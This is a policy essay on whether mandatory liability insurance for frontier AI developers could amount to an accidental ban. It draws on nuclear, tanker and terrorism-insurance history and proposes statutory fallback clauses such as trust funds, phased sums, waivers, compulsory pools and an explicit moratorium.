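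Developers this eager for cover should attract sellers. Suppose a developer offered $1 billion a year for $2 billion of cover. An insurer that saw a 1 in 10 chance each year of paying the full $2 billion would expect to pay out $200 million a year and collect $1 billion. Somebody would probably take the deal, perhaps a hedge fund through a catastrophe bond, if the law accepted such a seller. When an insurer says it will not cover AI at any price, it often means that it could not justify a high enough price to its regulators and shareholders.

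If the premium were 100% of the limit, the insurer would be holding the developer's own $2 billion, as a trust fund would. A trust fund of that size costs a developer about $120 million a year in lost returns. If the developer also has a 1% yearly chance of losing the whole fund, that adds an expected $20 million a year. A company that is only mildly risk-averse would therefore choose the trust if insurance cost much more than $140 million a year, or 7% of the limit.

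If the law accepts trust funds in place of insurance, a rich developer that can't buy insurance at the $2 billion level pays about as much as it would have for the insurance. It can keep training, so the shortage is not a de facto ban for that developer. But it would then have no outside insurer inspecting it, and those inspections were the main reason to make such a company buy cover. If lawmakers bar substitutes to get the inspections, a shortage of insurance could amount to a ban.

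### Reactors before 1957

In 1954 Congress allowed private companies to own and operate nuclear reactors. Few hurried to do so, because they did not know how much they might owe after an accident (U.S. Department of Energy, 2021). In *The Price-Anderson Act*, a draft report for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues (2021) call the lack of adequate insurance a significant impediment. Insurers would cover at most $60 million, or roughly $540 million in 2019 dollars. Trout suggests a similar limit for AI developers today, doubting that insurers would cover one for more than $500 million.

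At hearings in 1956 and 1957, power companies and equipment makers told Congress they would not build reactors unless it limited their liability. Chief Justice Burger described their position as "a categorical unwillingness" in the Supreme Court's 1978 opinion on a challenge to that limit. The companies stood to gain from the limit, and the Congressional Research Service wrote more cautiously that people "generally asserted" that nuclear power needed one.

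A lawsuit provides some evidence beyond the lobbying. Neighbors of two plants that Duke Power was building in the Carolinas sued to strike down the limit. After four days of hearings, a federal judge found a substantial likelihood that Duke could not finish and run the plants without the limit. The Supreme Court accepted this finding. It also considered the argument that the government would have built reactors itself if private companies had refused. Chief Justice Burger called this speculation and said it did not matter to the case, because private companies were running the plants.

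If an insurance requirement stopped private developers from training frontier models, a government that wanted such models might train its own, and victims of an accident would then have to sue the state.

The nuclear case is a poor guide to how AI developers behave without cover. No law required power companies to insure in 1956. They stayed out of nuclear power because they feared bankruptcy and were unsure of making a profit. AI developers can see similar dangers and have still raised tens of billions of dollars to train models.

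The nuclear case is a better guide to how a government behaves. Congress took three years to respond to the shortage of reactor insurance. It made reactor owners buy the $60 million of cover that insurers offered, promised $500 million of public money above that and capped the industry's liability at the total, $560 million. Representative Chet Holifield, the one dissenter in 1956, called this an uneconomic subsidy. A decade later, he defended it as chairman of the committee that had handled the bill. A shortage of AI cover might likewise end in a subsidy if politicians want the models built.

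The subsidy did shrink. From 1965, each extra dollar of cover that insurers sold replaced a dollar the government had promised, as Arceneaux and colleagues describe. In 1975 Congress required reactor owners to promise money for one another's accidents. By November 1982, when the eightieth large reactor received its license, those promises and private insurance had replaced the federal money almost entirely. That took 25 years and 80 reactors, and a pool of five AI developers could not phase out a subsidy the same way, by adding members.

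### Tankers and pollution guarantees

The Oil Pollution Act, which Congress passed in 1990 after the *Exxon Valdez* spill, required tanker owners to prove that they could pay for a spill in US waters. The mutual insurers that covered most of the world's tankers refused to sign the guarantees. They already insured owners against spills, but a guarantee would have let victims sue the insurers directly and taken away many of the insurers' usual defenses. Some people in the industry warned that tankers would stop calling at US ports when the rule took effect in December 1994. The Coast Guard kept its deadline, new companies began selling the guarantees, and tankers continued to call at US ports.

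For AI, this suggests that insurers' early refusal to offer cover may be partly a bargaining position, and that a firm deadline can bring in new sellers. It also suggests that legal terms can deter insurers as much as the danger itself. Insurers who would accept the underlying risk might still refuse to sell cover if an AI law banned exclusions, let victims sue the insurer and made it pay even when the developer had broken the policy's conditions.

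But the new sellers had an easier job than an AI insurer would. The law set a fixed sum for each ship according to its size, thousands of ships needed guarantees, and the owners' usual insurers still covered most spills. A start-up that guaranteed $2 billion for a frontier developer would have no experienced insurer to pay claims first.

As part of sanctions on Iran in 2012, the United States and its European allies cut off the liability insurance that tankers need to dock at nearly all major oil terminals. CSIS reports that Iranian oil exports plummeted. Japan still bought some Iranian oil because its government guaranteed the tankers. A lack of insurance stops an activity for long only if somebody keeps blocking substitutes for it, and other governments may not cooperate.

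### Terrorism cover after September 2001

Trout and colleagues write that the collapse of terrorism insurance "froze construction and grounded aviation" after the September 11 attacks, but the claim about aviation needs qualifying. The US government closed the country's airspace on the day of the attacks for security reasons. Later that month, aviation insurers gave airlines seven days' notice that they were withdrawing most of their cover for harm to people on the ground from war or terrorism. Many airlines could not legally or contractually fly without that cover. Within days, governments in the United States and Europe promised to fill the gap, and most planes kept flying.

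Construction took longer to recover. Lenders would not finance some large buildings without terrorism cover, and a year after the attacks a property industry group counted more than $15 billion of delayed or canceled projects. The group was lobbying for a federal backstop, so it had an incentive to overstate the total. Congress passed the backstop in November 2002, 14 months after the attacks.

The contrast suggests that governments act fastest when a stoppage is sudden and visible. If an AI law required cover for everyday operation, an insurer that canceled mid-year could force the shutdown of a model that hospitals and banks were using. Politicians would probably step in within days, as they did for airlines, and would have little time to ask for anything in return. If the law required cover only for new training runs, the halt would look more like the stalled buildings and might last a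 year or more, with developers lobbying for public money throughout.

In all these cases except the Iranian one, cover returned because the government wanted the activity to continue or because new sellers saw a profit. This suggests that a shortage of insurance is unlikely to stop an activity for long. The sample is biased, though, because an activity that ended for lack of insurance would have left no rescue to study.

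### What a refusal reveals

Some people would accept a halt because they think frontier AI must be too dangerous if no insurer will cover it. In AI Frontiers, Reti and Weil make a cautious version of this argument about unsold catastrophe bonds.

A refusal is stronger evidence that a developer is dangerous when insurers can tell safe developers from dangerous ones. Suppose a legislator thinks a developer is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and that insurers refuse 95% of dangerous developers whether or not they know much about AI. Insurers that know little would also refuse 80% of safe developers, while insurers that inspect developers well would refuse only 20% of them. By Bayes' rule, a refusal would raise the legislator's estimate that the developer is dangerous from 50% to about 54% if the insurers know little, and to about 83% if they inspect well.

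| What happens | Chance that the developer is dangerous |
|---|---|
| Before any insurer decides | 50% |
| Poorly informed insurers refuse | 54% |
| Well-informed insurers refuse | 83% |
| Poorly informed insurers sell | 20% |
| Well-informed insurers sell | 6% |

A refusal by poorly informed insurers barely changes the estimate, because they refuse nearly everyone. Today's insurers seem closer to this group. Insurance Thought Leadership, a trade site, reports that most insurers have decided for now that AI liability cannot be insured, and that underwriters who do sell cover price their uncertainty instead of the risk. A post from the Institute for Law & AI argues that liability insurers are unlikely to accurately model many of the most significant AI risks. A refusal would be much more worrying if insurers had examined five developers and turned down only one.

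Even a well-informed insurer may refuse a developer for reasons unrelated to that developer's safety. Suppose a reinsurer limits its total AI exposure to $2 billion because several developers could have disasters at once. If it has already backed four developers for $500 million each, it will refuse a fifth, even if the fifth is the safest. Under a strict mandate, the order in which companies applied would then determine which of them had to stop. Investors may also decline to back AI insurance, however safe the developers are, if they can earn more from hurricane insurance.

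A lack of available insurance doesn't by itself show that an activity is too dangerous to allow. Since 2020, most insurers have excluded pandemics from the policies that replace a restaurant's lost income, yet restaurants aren't considered too dangerous to open.

An offer of cover can also mislead, because the insurer's losses stop at the policy limit. For example, two developers might each want a $500 million policy. One has a 1% yearly chance of a $500 million accident and cannot cause anything worse. The other has a 0.1% yearly chance of the same accident and a 0.5% chance of a $1 trillion disaster. The insurer would expect to pay about $5 million a year on the first policy and $3 million on the second, though the second developer is far more dangerous.

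| | First developer | Second developer |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer's expected loss per year | $5 million | $3 million |
| Society's expected loss per year | $5 million | About $5 billion |

The insurer would charge the second developer less, although that developer's expected harm to society is about a thousand times greater. If insurers were short of capital, they might refuse the first developer and cover the second. A law that used insurability as a test of safety would then stop the developer with the lower expected harm.

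A halt could instead be justified on grounds of fairness, without treating insurers' refusal as evidence. On this view, a company should not expose strangers to a harm it could never compensate them for, even if the harm is unlikely. A trust fund would satisfy that principle for losses up to the size of the fund, but nothing would satisfy it for societal-scale losses. The principle would also rule out some large dams and perhaps nuclear power.

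Neighbors of the Duke plants made a related complaint, that the liability cap left them to bear the cost of the worst accidents. The Supreme Court ruled against them. Burger acknowledged that any cap was arbitrary, but thought that an accident costing more than $560 million was extremely unlikely and that Congress had promised to take whatever action was necessary after one. The Three Mile Island accident came nine months later, but the claims stayed well within the cap, so Congress did not have to act on that promise.

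### Whether a halt would be a success

In a July 2026 essay, Weil responds to the complaint that premiums could be too high. If a developer has to slow down because it cannot afford the premium for an activity, Weil writes, "that is the system working", because the premium deters activities that are not worth their risk to society. This is the standard economic argument for making companies pay for the harm they cause, and it is sound when the premium reflects that harm.

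If a developer cannot afford to insure against a rare catastrophe, that may not mean its project should stop. In the earlier example, a $2 billion policy against a disaster with a 1 in 100 yearly chance had a premium of $212 million. Only $20 million of that was the expected loss, and most of the rest was the cost of capital. The premium would stop a project that earned $150 million a year, although the project's expected harm was only $20 million. But if the same project could also cause a trillion-dollar disaster, the premium would be far too low.

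Weil's answer covers unaffordable premiums but does not settle what should happen when nobody will sell cover. Under his 2024 proposal, a developer needed an insurer to go ahead, so it could not have proceeded if every insurer refused. In 2026 he limits the requirement to what he calls the insurable layer, the harms that private capital can pay for, and leaves larger disasters to other tools, such as shared liability among developers and public backstops. If lawmakers measured that layer correctly, the required cover would always be available, but it is hard to measure before the market exists.

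Trout writes that stopping AI development altogether because nobody sells insurance would be a "pyrrhic victory" in the effort to make AI safe and secure. He wants an insurance requirement to create a specialist insurer, which would have nothing to inspect if training stopped. His employer would also lose its market. His argument is still valid if continued development under an insurer's supervision is safer than no development, but anyone who thinks frontier training is too dangerous to continue would reject that assumption.

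CSIS also treats a halt as a failure, chiefly because it wants American businesses to adopt AI. It warns that, at worst, a general loss of cover could bring the AI boom "to a screeching halt", and contrasts this with China, which has announced measures to make AI insurance cheaper and easier to get. Its warning is mostly about companies that use AI losing the cover they have now, whereas a mandate would require frontier developers to carry cover they have never had.

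No prominent campaigner appears to have proposed an insurance shortage as a way to achieve a pause in AI development. The Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, does not require insurance in its 2026 model bill.

If insurers refused to offer cover, an insurance requirement could have the same effect as a pause, and it might win votes from legislators who would never vote for a pause, because insurance sounds moderate. But this kind of pause would be badly designed. It would end when an insurer agreed to offer cover, whether or not anybody had made the models safer. If the law accepted trust funds or captive insurers, the pause would apply to small developers and not to the richest ones, which do most of the frontier training. And if voters discovered that a law presented to them as consumer protection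 was really a ban, they might repeal the insurance requirement along with the pause.

### Clauses for when cover is unavailable

A legislature can avoid an accidental ban by writing into the law what happens when developers cannot buy the required cover.

| Clause | How it prevents an accidental ban | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement falls to what insurers sell | Nobody has to buy cover that does not exist | Insurers' refusal could shrink it to almost nothing |
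| Trust fund for the shortfall | Developers can replace the missing cover | Small developers cannot afford it |
| Phased sums | Insurers and developers get time to prepare | The first years have little cover |
| Temporary waivers | A regulator can let training continue | Waivers may become routine |
| Compulsory pool | Somebody must sell the cover | The pool may have to accept reckless developers |
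| Explicit moratorium | Legislators choose to stop training openly | It is much harder to pass |

The nuclear law uses the first clause. It requires large reactors to carry the most financial protection that private insurers offer, as American Nuclear Insurers explains, and the launch rules similarly cap the amount they require. This keeps unavailable cover from amounting to a ban, but it lets insurers decide how much protection the public gets. Developers would also have a reason to look for cover half-heartedly and then report that none was available.

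The law could require developers to cover any shortfall in insurance with a trust fund. If the law required $2 billion and insurers would sell only $500 million, the developer would have to put the other $1.5 billion in trust, at a cost of about $90 million a year. The developer would then have a reason to encourage insurers to sell more, because every extra $100 million of insurance would free $100 million of its own money. The law could reduce the total for small developers or exempt them, as Congress did for nonprofit universities with research reactors in 1958.

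Raising the required cover in stages would help because nobody yet knows how much insurers will sell. A law might require $300 million in its first year, $500 million in its second and $2 billion in its fourth. The tanker case suggests that the dates should be firm. If insurers and developers expect a postponement, they have little reason to set up a mutual or design a new policy, and the shortage they predict will happen. A regulator could publish the quotes developers receive before each increase, so legislators could see whether the next sum was realistic.

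Waivers would cover cases that the schedule did not foresee. A developer could apply after several insurers had refused it, and the regulator could let it train for six months if it accepted outside inspections and put some money in trust. The regulator should have to publish its reasons, and the waiver should expire automatically. If every developer held a waiver with no expiry date, the law would in effect be repealed. The regulator would also need to ask why the insurers refused, because a developer that lost its cover after a bad inspection should not get the same waiver as one that applied after reinsurers had run out of capacity.

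Trout proposes threatening developers with a compulsory pool unless they form a mutual, which he expects to be cheaper and better at preventing losses. A pool would end the shortage, but if it had to sell to everyone, it could not refuse cover, which is an insurer's strongest means of enforcing safety. The law could let the pool refuse a developer on stated safety grounds and let the developer appeal to the regulator. A refusal would then be a finding about that developer, based on evidence the developer could contest.

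Trout has also proposed that the government cover the uninsurable part of the risk for a mandatory fee. A developer could then always comply by paying, so unless the agency set the fee high enough to act as a ban, it would not stop a training run that should not happen at all.

A legislature that wants to stop frontier training can pass an explicit moratorium. The moratorium would specify the training runs it covered, apply to rich and poor developers alike, and set out what evidence would end it, such as a demonstration that a developer can contain its own agents during testing. Officials would have to defend it in public and in court. A moratorium would not compensate anybody, so a law could combine it with insurance by requiring $500 million of cover for ordinary accidents and separately forbidding any training run that failed a named safety test.
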